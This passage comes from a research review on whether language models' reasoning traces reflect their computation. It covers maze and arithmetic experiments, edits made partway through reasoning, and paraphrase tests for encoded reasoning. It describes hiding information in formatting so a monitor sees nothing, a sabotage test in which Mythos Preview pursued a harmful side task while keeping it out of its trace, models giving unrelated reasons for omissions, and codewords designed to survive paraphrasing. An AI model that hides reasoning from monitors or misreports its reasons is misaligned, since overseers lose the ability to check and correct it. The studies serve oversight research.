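| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

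The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. The models trained on correct traces also reached some correct plans after invalid traces. When each model was tested on the kind of maze it had trained on, 2.3% of the Wilson model's correct plans and 18.9% of the random-wall model's correct plans followed invalid traces.

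A larger share of correct plans followed invalid traces on problems that needed a longer search. Another model was trained on Wilson mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 12% of its correct plans followed invalid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 48% of its correct plans followed invalid traces.

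Reinforcement learning raised the random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes and still produced no valid traces.

Trace length did not reliably reflect how much work a maze required. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, the rank correlation between trace length and A* log length was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. When the start and goal lay in open space with no maze between them, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

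### What an irrelevant log could add

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, which looks like a very large length effect. The text of a swapped trace cannot help, because the experimenters paired logs and mazes at random and the model learned to write logs unrelated to its maze. But the trace positions, often thousands of them, can still attend to the maze, and the model could be using them for hidden computation, as small transformers trained on dots do.

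The logs may also have improved training. Even a log from the wrong maze shows which coordinates are neighbours and how to count distance, and it gives the model far more text to learn from than a plan alone. The 73-point gain may therefore combine extra computation with better training. Training a model with the logs replaced by equally long strings of dots would help separate the two effects.

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on Wilson mazes with the logs written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models. Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on plans alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing beyond the plans. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 78.2% with plans only, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones, so the meaning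 of the trace helped there. On cave mazes, however, the model did best with plans only.

When the experimenters swapped only some of the traces in a smaller Wilson set, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The initial fall suggests that a model trained mostly on correct traces uses them, because otherwise swapping a few should have had little effect on accuracy. The fall could also occur because a mixture of the two kinds is harder to learn.

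### The wrong solution to a maths problem

Swapped traces were much less useful in grade-school maths. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and the exact steps needed to solve them. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs each marsh has.

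All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, and each has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. This problem takes five operations, including steps that only copy a value.

The checker requires each step to use exactly the right quantities, in a possible order and with correct arithmetic, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. They differed only in their training traces:

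- Clean traces contained the correct steps and nothing else.
- Swapped traces came from unrelated problems.
- Shuffled traces had their first sentences replaced by a block of the same tokens in random order, while the remaining sentences stayed intact.

Because many products come out as zero, a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
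|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, less than the model that wrote no trace. Both models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, which raised their averages. On problems with exactly 15 operations, the clean model was 79 points ahead of the swapped model. The swapped model wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth for two different problems, so its trace was close to fixed filler. Swapping in only traces with the right number of operations made no real difference.

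Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces did better in the mazes because the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of the same size, while harder iGSM problems require more steps in sequence. This fits the theory that extra positions add room for parallel work but no serial depth. But Valmeekam and colleagues reported results on longer searches only for correct traces, so nobody knows whether swapped traces would have failed there too.

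The shuffled models show that a trace can help without being valid. With 30% of sentences shuffled, accuracy on 15-operation problems was 50 points higher than with no trace. But most of each trace was still readable, and even the scrambled part still contained the values. In one problem, the model needed a value of 22, then 22 + 15 = 37, which becomes 14, and then 22 + 14 = 36, which becomes 13. All these numbers appear in the scrambled block, but in an unreadable order. The first readable sentence then uses the correct 13 and continues the calculation. The checker rejects this trace even though it contains the values the calculation needs.

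### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even the clean model's traces became less reliable on harder problems. The share of its correct answers that had invalid traces rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, half of these invalid traces had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake in that half only by checking the steps against the problem.

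Many of the mistakes could not have changed the answer. In one trace, the model had to add 7 to the number of organs in an owl but added it to the number of cells instead, and both were 0. On problems with 23 operations, 750 invalid traces preceded correct answers, and 353 of them contained a mistake that either left the value unchanged or was cancelled by a later multiplication by zero. An invalid trace therefore doesn't show that the model reached its answer without using the trace.

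A valid trace was still a strong sign of a correct answer. At 23 operations, the clean model answered correctly in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of cases with an invalid one, according to Puduppully and colleagues' counts.

The rate of invalid traces may also depend on how well the model learned the task. In the original iGSM experiments, 76.8% of problems with 23 operations received both a correct answer and a valid trace, compared with 39.7% for this clean model. Doubling the training barely narrowed the gap. Separate runs with the same training setup differed by ten percentage points in accuracy at 23 operations, so the small advantage of the 10% shuffled model is probably noise.

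The iGSM paper took short traces as evidence of planning, because its models computed only the quantities each question required. Puduppully and colleagues found that this behavior depended on the training examples. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations left out all the unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the clean model.

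In another test, the question at the end of a problem was changed to ask about a different quantity, and the clean model sometimes continued towards the original one. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. The rate is low, but nearly all the extra steps led towards the original quantity.

### Damaged steps and damaged order

Fine-tuning a capable model on damaged traces is a different test, because the model can already do arithmetic and reason in writing. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long traces from a stronger reasoning model. They damaged the traces in various ways before training, then had each fine-tuned model generate its own traces on four sets of maths problems.

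| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

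Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. This holds when a moderate share of the digits is replaced, but performance collapsed when all of them were. That may be partly because the model also learned to write random digits in its answers. The distinction between structure and content is also not very sharp, because replacing steps with steps from other problems both breaks the order of the argument and removes information about the original problem.

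These results are evidence that length is not the main benefit of reasoning traces. The model trained on fully shuffled steps wrote longer responses than the one trained on correct traces, but was no more accurate than the original model. More than 92% of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was no earlier reasoning to reconsider. The model trained with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as the original model and scored 53.5%.

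A model fine-tuned on traces with many wrong digits can learn when to check its work or try another method, and still write correct digits of its own in the test. Its success therefore does not show that a model can ignore wrong numbers while it is solving a problem. Damaging traces during training can have a very different effect from altering a trace the model is currently using.

### A trace that only the model can read

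A trace can also be useful without being readable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens, with names such as TOKEN_A, to existing models. They trained the models to write sequences of up to 128 of these tokens in place of an English trace, and call this abstract chain of thought.

The new tokens mean nothing at first, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first phase of training, they come after an English trace and can attend to it. The answer can attend only to the question and the new tokens, so information from the English trace can reach it only through the new tokens' positions. In the second phase, the model learns to write the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of these two phases, reinforcement learning rewards token sequences that lead to good answers.

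One question is how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. The model wrote a string of abstract tokens and then gave the correct answer, 1,116. An English trace for the same question contained two cases and several corrections for double counting.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with abstract tokens, using an average of 144 tokens including the answer. With English traces and similar training, it scored 92.6% and used 1,671 tokens. With pause tokens, it scored 78.6% and used almost as many tokens as with abstract ones. Part of that 12-point difference could come from the abstract model's more elaborate training.

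Two other tests are more informative. Ramji and colleagues repeated the training with different numbers of distinct new tokens. With only one, sequences can differ only in length. Accuracy generally rose as they added more, up to a point, so it matters which tokens a sequence contains as well as how many. Putting the abstract tokens in random order lowered the score on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's 82.4%. The score may also have dropped simply because the random order was unfamiliar.

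These abstract tokens are relevant but unreadable, the reverse of the swapped logs in the maze experiment. They encode reasoning by design, but they didn't replace readable working on the hardest problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the model produced 3,438 tokens on average, and at most 128 of them could be abstract. Nearly all the rest must have been ordinary text in its response.

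### Whether to treat traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop describing the tokens in a trace as reasoning or thinking. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whether or not the trace is valid. The words in a trace, even "hmm" and "aha", may not serve the purpose they would in a person's rough work. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens improve performance, but they worry that users will trust an answer because its trace looks convincing.

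They also dispute DeepSeek's description of an "aha" in its R1 model as a moment of insight, because the next forward pass differs only by one extra token. A single token can pass on a result that later steps need, so this argument is weaker than it seems, but the word "aha" alone is still poor evidence of insight.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. In his view, the tokens help the model retrieve something like a solution from its training. Related words may help even if they don't form an argument. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told the magazine that the model behind a recent mathematical proof reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had published only a rewritten summary, which is weak evidence about the original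 trace. The researchers interviewed accepted that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the newest ones.

The mumbling account fits the small maze models better than it fits iGSM. Swapped iGSM traces have the right style and vocabulary, but the model trained on them scored only 16.5% on problems with 20 operations, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on clean traces. Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, conclude that the meaning of a trace matters for generalisation, even though a useful trace need not be a valid derivation.

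The maze results also don't show how models trained on correct traces work. The swapped model's success shows that a model can learn the task without meaningful traces, but the correct-trace model has different weights and may solve the same maze in a different way, one that depends on the meaning of its trace. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret. To find out whether a particular model uses its trace, an experimenter has to change what that model has written, as Zhu and colleagues did with the carries in long multiplication.

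## Altering a trace while the model is still reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted models partway through their own traces, altered the text and let them carry on. The 2023 mistake-insertion test worked in a similar way, but the 2026 study used models trained to reason at length. All nine were open-weight, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

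The problems came from competition maths (600), science (231) and logic (326), and the experimenters kept only those that all nine models had solved. They truncated each trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven alterations, and had the same model write eight continuations. This produced about 1.5 million continuations for maths alone.

### One problem and seven alterations

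One problem asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of N makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than 9N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N is 64. The table shows what the experimenters did to one trace for this problem, and how a 14-billion-parameter model continued in the four cases where they print its reply.

| Alteration | Text the model had to continue from | How it continued |
|---|---|---|
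| Correct step from another model | The new number is 500 + 10a + b | Wrote "Wait", tried the example 23 and accepted the step |
| Paraphrase | The whole trace so far, in other words | – |
| Random characters | The last step, with stray characters making up a third of it | – |
| Wikipedia text | A passage about the federal government's power to end slavery | Wrote that this was about the Civil War and went back to the problem |
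| Wrong step | The new number is 500 plus the original, and 12 less than nine times the original | – |
| False fact | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front | Rejected the claim and restated the condition in the problem |
| Unrelated reasoning | The start of a train of thought about biased datasets | Wrote about facial recognition, then went back to the problem |

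The "wrong step" in this example is correct, since it is the equation that solves the problem. Another language model wrote these steps under instructions to make them wrong, but some of the others may also be correct.

### How often the models recovered

The next table gives the percentage of continuations that still reached the right answer on the maths problems. The first figure in each cell is for traces altered 10% of the way through, and the second is for traces altered 90% of the way through.

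| Alteration | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct step | 85.1 → 96.2 | 99.0 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 |
| Paraphrase | 79.1 → 94.5 | 81.3 → 96.9 | 99.5 → 99.7 | 99.1 → 99.1 |
| Random characters | 80.2 → 92.8 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 98.5 → 97.8 |
| Wikipedia text | 73.0 → 83.1 | 98.0 → 99.1 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 84.7 → 76.5 |
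| Wrong step | 81.6 → 93.3 | 98.8 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 99.4 → 98.7 |
| False fact | 82.9 → 93.7 | 99.0 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 98.3 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 82.5 → 87.4 | 91.8 → 98.8 | 48.7 → 80.4 | 96.6 → 87.7 |

The correct step is the best baseline because it leaves nothing to repair. Relative to that baseline, an early false fact lowered the smallest model's score by about two points and did not lower the 14-billion-parameter model's score. Later alterations generally did less harm, probably because the text before them already contained most of the solution. QwQ-32B was an exception, since Wikipedia text and unrelated reasoning harmed it more near the end.

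Model size affected recovery mainly at the small end of the range. Among the four distilled Qwen models, recovery from an early false fact was 82.9% at 1.5 billion parameters and between 98% and 99% at 7, 14 and 32 billion. EXAONE, one of the largest models, had the worst result of all, recovering from early unrelated reasoning less than half the time in maths and about half the time in science.

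The experimenters also tried having a different model continue a trace after they altered it 30% of the way through. The smallest model recovered 65.3% of the time from its own traces and 67.1% of the time from QwQ's, while QwQ recovered 97.1% of the time from the smallest model's. Recovery therefore depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which model began it.

Inserting several wrong steps lowered accuracy more than inserting one. On logic problems, the experimenters inserted up to five, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, while QwQ's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

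### Recovery costs extra tokens

The models could write as much as they liked after the alteration, and they often wrote a lot more, so a high recovery rate is not enough to show that the content of the trace doesn't matter. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each new trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original.

| Alteration | Change in length, average of nine models | Change in length, median model |
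|---|---:|---:|
| Correct step | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters | +86% | +18% |
| Wikipedia text | +229% | +158% |
| Wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| False fact | +64% | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | +96% | +35% |

One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, distorts the averages. Its traces became about five times as long even after a harmless correct step, so most of that growth can't come from repairing damage. The medians, which better represent a typical model, show that a false fact made the trace about a fifth longer, while Wikipedia text more than doubled its length. The smallest model's traces grew by 665% after Wikipedia text.

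In the two-digit problem, the model responded to the false fact by writing out the correct relationship again. It had what it needed to rebuild the step because the original question and most of the earlier trace were still in its context. The rest of its solution could then use the new text instead of the damaged step. A right answer therefore shows only that the model could do without that particular step, since it may still have needed the information in it.

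The extra writing also means the experiment doesn't hold length fixed. The model gets more positions, more serial depth and new content at once. A recovery rate can't separate their effects, so treating it as either a content effect or a length effect would be misleading.

### Doubt after an alteration, and its absence after a paraphrase

Models often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after an alteration. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the next 20 sentences by whether they expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after most alterations, especially irrelevant or misleading ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. This share was only slightly higher in traces that ended in the right answer.

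Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. On maths, six of the nine models scored 6 to 19 points lower after an early paraphrase than after a correct step. The other three, EXAONE, QwQ and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, lost less than one point.

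Lost content probably doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 paraphrased maths traces to be equivalent to the originals. Even if the other seven had all led to wrong answers, they would account for at most seven points of lost accuracy, and five of the models lost more than ten. Changes in length don't explain the drop well either. QwQ's traces became 44% shorter after paraphrasing with almost no loss of accuracy, while Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces more than tripled in length and its accuracy fell by 19 points.

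Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important means of recovery, but the evidence is mixed. On logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after each alteration. This raised recovery from early unrelated reasoning by 20.5 points, but from early paraphrases by only 3.0 and from early wrong steps by 0.9. A single word may be too little to undo a change of style, or the paraphrase may do harm in some other way. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) offers some support from four ordinary chat models. Inserted expressions of uncertainty, written as percentages, steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

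The paraphrase result also makes encoded reasoning harder to detect, because a change of style alone may lower accuracy. Retraining a model on paraphrased traces reduces this problem because the model learns to write in the new style.

### Errors on harder problems

Because the smallest model had to be able to solve every problem, the problems were probably easy for the larger ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how difficulty affects recovery from errors. They damaged one step of a correct trace, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

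| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the harder question sets. Without interference, it solved 86.5% of GSM8K, 74.8% of MMLU and 57.9% of Big-Bench Hard. The sets also received different kinds of damage, but the pattern held when the damage was the same. Changing a number or an operator misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the harder arithmetic in Big-Bench Hard. The size of the numerical error made almost no difference. The reasoning model in the last row followed errors less often, as von Recum and colleagues' results would suggest.

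The Big-Bench Hard figures are probably too high. In a random sample checked by hand, Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The gap arose mostly because the automatic scoring had marked correct answers as wrong. The arithmetic figure should be more reliable because those answers are whole numbers, which are easy to match.

Jia and Mu call the trace "decorative" when the model recovers from an error silently, without mentioning it. Their protocol can't establish that the trace is decorative, because the answer may depend on the new steps the model writes. The labelling is also unstable, since the share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the instructions given to the language model that did the labelling. The rate at which the model followed errors did not change.

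Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* has the same problem. It reports that an inserted error left the answer unchanged in about a fifth of trials with eleven frontier models, but in some of those trials the model may have corrected the error. One way to look for corrections the model makes without writing them down is to score the continued reasoning and the final answer separately. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this after inserting an error such as 3 + 4 = 6. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes models that openly correct an inserted step from those that follow it.

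### Answering straight after the damage

An experimenter can prevent the model from repairing a damaged trace by giving it the finished trace and asking for the answer immediately. This keeps the length nearly fixed, but the model may copy an answer stated in the trace. Garcia measured this effect in *The Last Word Often Wins*, using worked GSM8K solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24".

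With these solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 97%. Damaging the first or middle third made no real difference, but damaging the final third lowered the score to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, damaging the final third lowered the score by only 4 points instead of 76. This suggests that most of the original drop came from damaging the answer line rather than the reasoning near the end.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the same model's accuracy.

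| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Damaged reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Damaging the reasoning lowered the model's score by only 5 points when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points when the reasoning was correct. But the reasoning still had some influence. With a wrong answer line, the model scored 40% after correct reasoning and 2% after damaged reasoning.

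Larger models tended to copy a wrong final line less often. Qwen 2.5-3B copied it 63% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 100%, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. These rates also depend on the wording, the model family and the position of the wrong answer. In a separate run with a plainer final line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

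These results don't show that the smaller models had settled on their answers before reasoning. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. It needed its steps to reach an answer, but when a finished solution stated an answer, the model tended to copy it.

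The worked solutions still raised the model's accuracy from 6% to 96% with the answer line removed, but damaging any one third of them lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. The thirds apparently overlap enough for the model to make up for damage to one of them. An experiment that damages one step at a time can therefore make every step look unimportant even when the trace as a whole is essential.

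Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, gave models a fixed trace and found that they did substantially better than with no trace, even when all its words were shuffled. Like the shuffled iGSM traces, these shuffled traces still contained the relevant words and numbers, and possibly the answer.

Letting a model continue after a step is damaged can hide that step's importance, because the model replaces it. Forcing it to answer instead can exaggerate the importance of the last line, since the model can simply copy the answer from there.

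### Whether models notice the edits

If a model could tell that someone had edited its trace, it might respond differently because it suspected a test. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces they gave to four large open-weight reasoning models and asked the models whether each trace had been changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

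The models detected edits to a trace no better than chance when they were not warned that edits were possible. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. On science and general-knowledge questions, they mostly failed to notice even when the second half of the trace was missing. They were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

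Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was. Every model located deleted or paraphrased steps less than 10% of the time. For inserted steps unrelated to the problem, success ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. In a related test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the one before.

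These results fit with the recoveries described earlier, because a model can write that a passage about slavery has nothing to do with its problem without recognising that someone else put it there. After the unrelated reasoning about biased datasets, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that it had gone "a bit off track", as if the digression were its own. Stronger closed models might notice edits more often, but their developers don't let outsiders edit their traces. Napa and colleagues summarise earlier informal tests by Cywiński and colleagues, which also found that models rarely flagged edits, though they did so more often when an edit contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

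### Inserted thoughts that change the answer

A model can check a claim inserted into its reasoning about a maths problem. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used questions where it can't, such as a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein for the scientists question. They then began the model's trace with a thought about avoiding that item and let it continue from there.

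The inserted thought gave either an extreme reason for omitting the item, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The table shows how often the item still appeared, and how often the model gave the inserted reason when the experimenters asked why it had omitted the item.

| Model | Item appears, no insertion | Item appears, extreme reason | Item appears, plausible reason | Admits extreme reason | Admits plausible reason |
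|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

This is unusually direct evidence of a content effect. Inserting a sentence or two adds very little length, yet it removed the expected item from more than half of the answers in every model. But the inserted text is close to an instruction, and nothing in the question contradicts it. The result shows that models act on instruction-like text in their traces, which is easier to demonstrate than dependence on each step of a derivation.

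In a case study, models attributed the omission to the user's request when the text appeared in the user's prompt, but treated it as their own decision when the same text appeared in the trace. When asked afterwards about a missing item, they usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked about the item even when the model had kept it in its list.

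## Retraining models on paraphrased traces

Paraphrasing a trace, unlike inserting an error, is meant to remove only encoded reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how a model could encode one bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, then use that bit later in its trace. A monitor would see only formatting. If a second model reworded the trace and chose the list style at random, it would remove the stored bit but keep the readable steps.

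But a change of style alone may lower accuracy, as von Recum and colleagues' mid-reasoning paraphrases suggested. Formatting can also lower it. In an exploratory test at Anthropic, Roger asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to split its thoughts into marked blocks without rewording anything, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark dropped by 7%. A retrained model writes in the paraphrased style itself, so nobody has to edit its text during the test.

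### The first test, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger ran this experiment in 2025, in four steps:

1. He took 10,000 maths traces with correct answers from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version saved during training.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded each trace. Its instructions standardised the formatting, and random sampling varied the wording.
3. He fine-tuned the base model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, on the original traces. He fine-tuned a second copy on the reworded ones.
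4. Each copy then answered the same MATH problems, writing its own trace and answer from beginning to end.

If the original model relied on a code in its wording and the rewording destroyed that code, the second copy should do worse. The two scores were very close. Roger's later estimates imply a gap of about 1.4 points, with a standard error of about one point on each score.

Accuracy was more than 50 points lower without a trace, so a trace of some kind was clearly necessary. Roger also trained a weaker base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The filler was long and the model had practised writing it, so neither shortness nor unfamiliarity explains the failure. But the training gave the model no guidance on what to compute while it counted. Pfau and colleagues' small transformers also failed to use dots without written examples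 of the hidden steps.

In another condition, Roger deleted words from the traces at random before training. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals had contained a fragile code, they should have been more sensitive to missing words, but Roger considered this evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text anyway.

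The paraphrases did not always preserve the meaning. One problem asked for the cosecant of 330°, which is −2. The original trace reached −2, followed it with "Actually, hang on" and rechecked the calculation. The paraphraser replaced "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong", although the result was right. The model trained on paraphrases learned to write the same phrase after correct values. Its accuracy barely fell, so the test can miss changes that have little effect on the final answer. It could also miss a code that helped only slightly.

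### Repeating the test on newer Claude models

Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Claude Mythos Preview in April, as the latter's *System Card* (2026) describes.

| Model that wrote the traces | Number of traces | Paraphraser | Test questions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 |
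| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal maths benchmark |

In both newer tests, the copies trained on paraphrased traces performed very similarly to those trained on the originals. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Mythos Preview uses from its traces on maths tasks.

For the newer tests, Anthropic also updated the paraphrasing instructions, because the original paraphraser more often copied large chunks of text instead of rewording them. Any code hidden in the wording of a copied passage would have survived, so the 2025 result is weaker evidence than its close scores suggest.

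Both newer tests used traces from checkpoints earlier than the final model, after most of the reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects that a code would develop gradually, so it would already have been visible at that stage. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has observed such a code forming in a model of this size.

The result also does not cover information the model leaves out of its trace. In one of Anthropic's sabotage tests, Mythos Preview had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With a large reasoning budget, it tended to write only about its main task. Paraphrasing cannot reveal a plan that was never in the text, and Anthropic warns that the likely absence of encoded reasoning does not mean the model writes down everything a monitor would need.

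Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on encoded content. Its tests of the trace cover other properties, such as whether the model can avoid certain words on request. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser, harder to interpret, and more jargon-heavy than that of earlier models. That makes a paraphrase test more useful, because reading the traces is a less reliable way to check for encoded content. It would also make the test harder to run, since a paraphraser could misunderstand the jargon and lose a step.

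### Two readings of every result

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither outcome of the test has a clear interpretation. (Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text.) Equal scores may mean that there was no code, that the code survived the rewording, or that the base model never learned to use the code from a few thousand examples. A drop in accuracy may mean that the rewording destroyed a code, removed reasoning steps, or made the text harder to learn from.

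Their own experiments include a code that could plausibly survive paraphrasing. They trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A paraphraser that preserves meaning would probably keep "Sun". Both sets of traces would then contain the same codewords, and the base model could learn them equally well from either.

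Anwar and colleagues measure the hidden information in a trace as the amount it raises the accuracy of the model that wrote it, minus the amount it raises the accuracy of a reader that was not taught the code. With the four codewords, the traces raised the writer's accuracy by 52 points. A similar model without codeword training gained only about 4 points, while one that had learned just "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37. This comparison can detect a code that resists paraphrasing, but the second reader must have similar abilities. If it is weaker, the difference may reflect ability rather than a code.

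They also tried to remove the code by training paraphrasers. A paraphraser rewarded only for solving the task and preserving the writer's answer did not make the traces much more useful to the untaught reader. A paraphraser rewarded for closing the gap between the readers made the traces much more useful to the untaught reader and no less useful to the writer.

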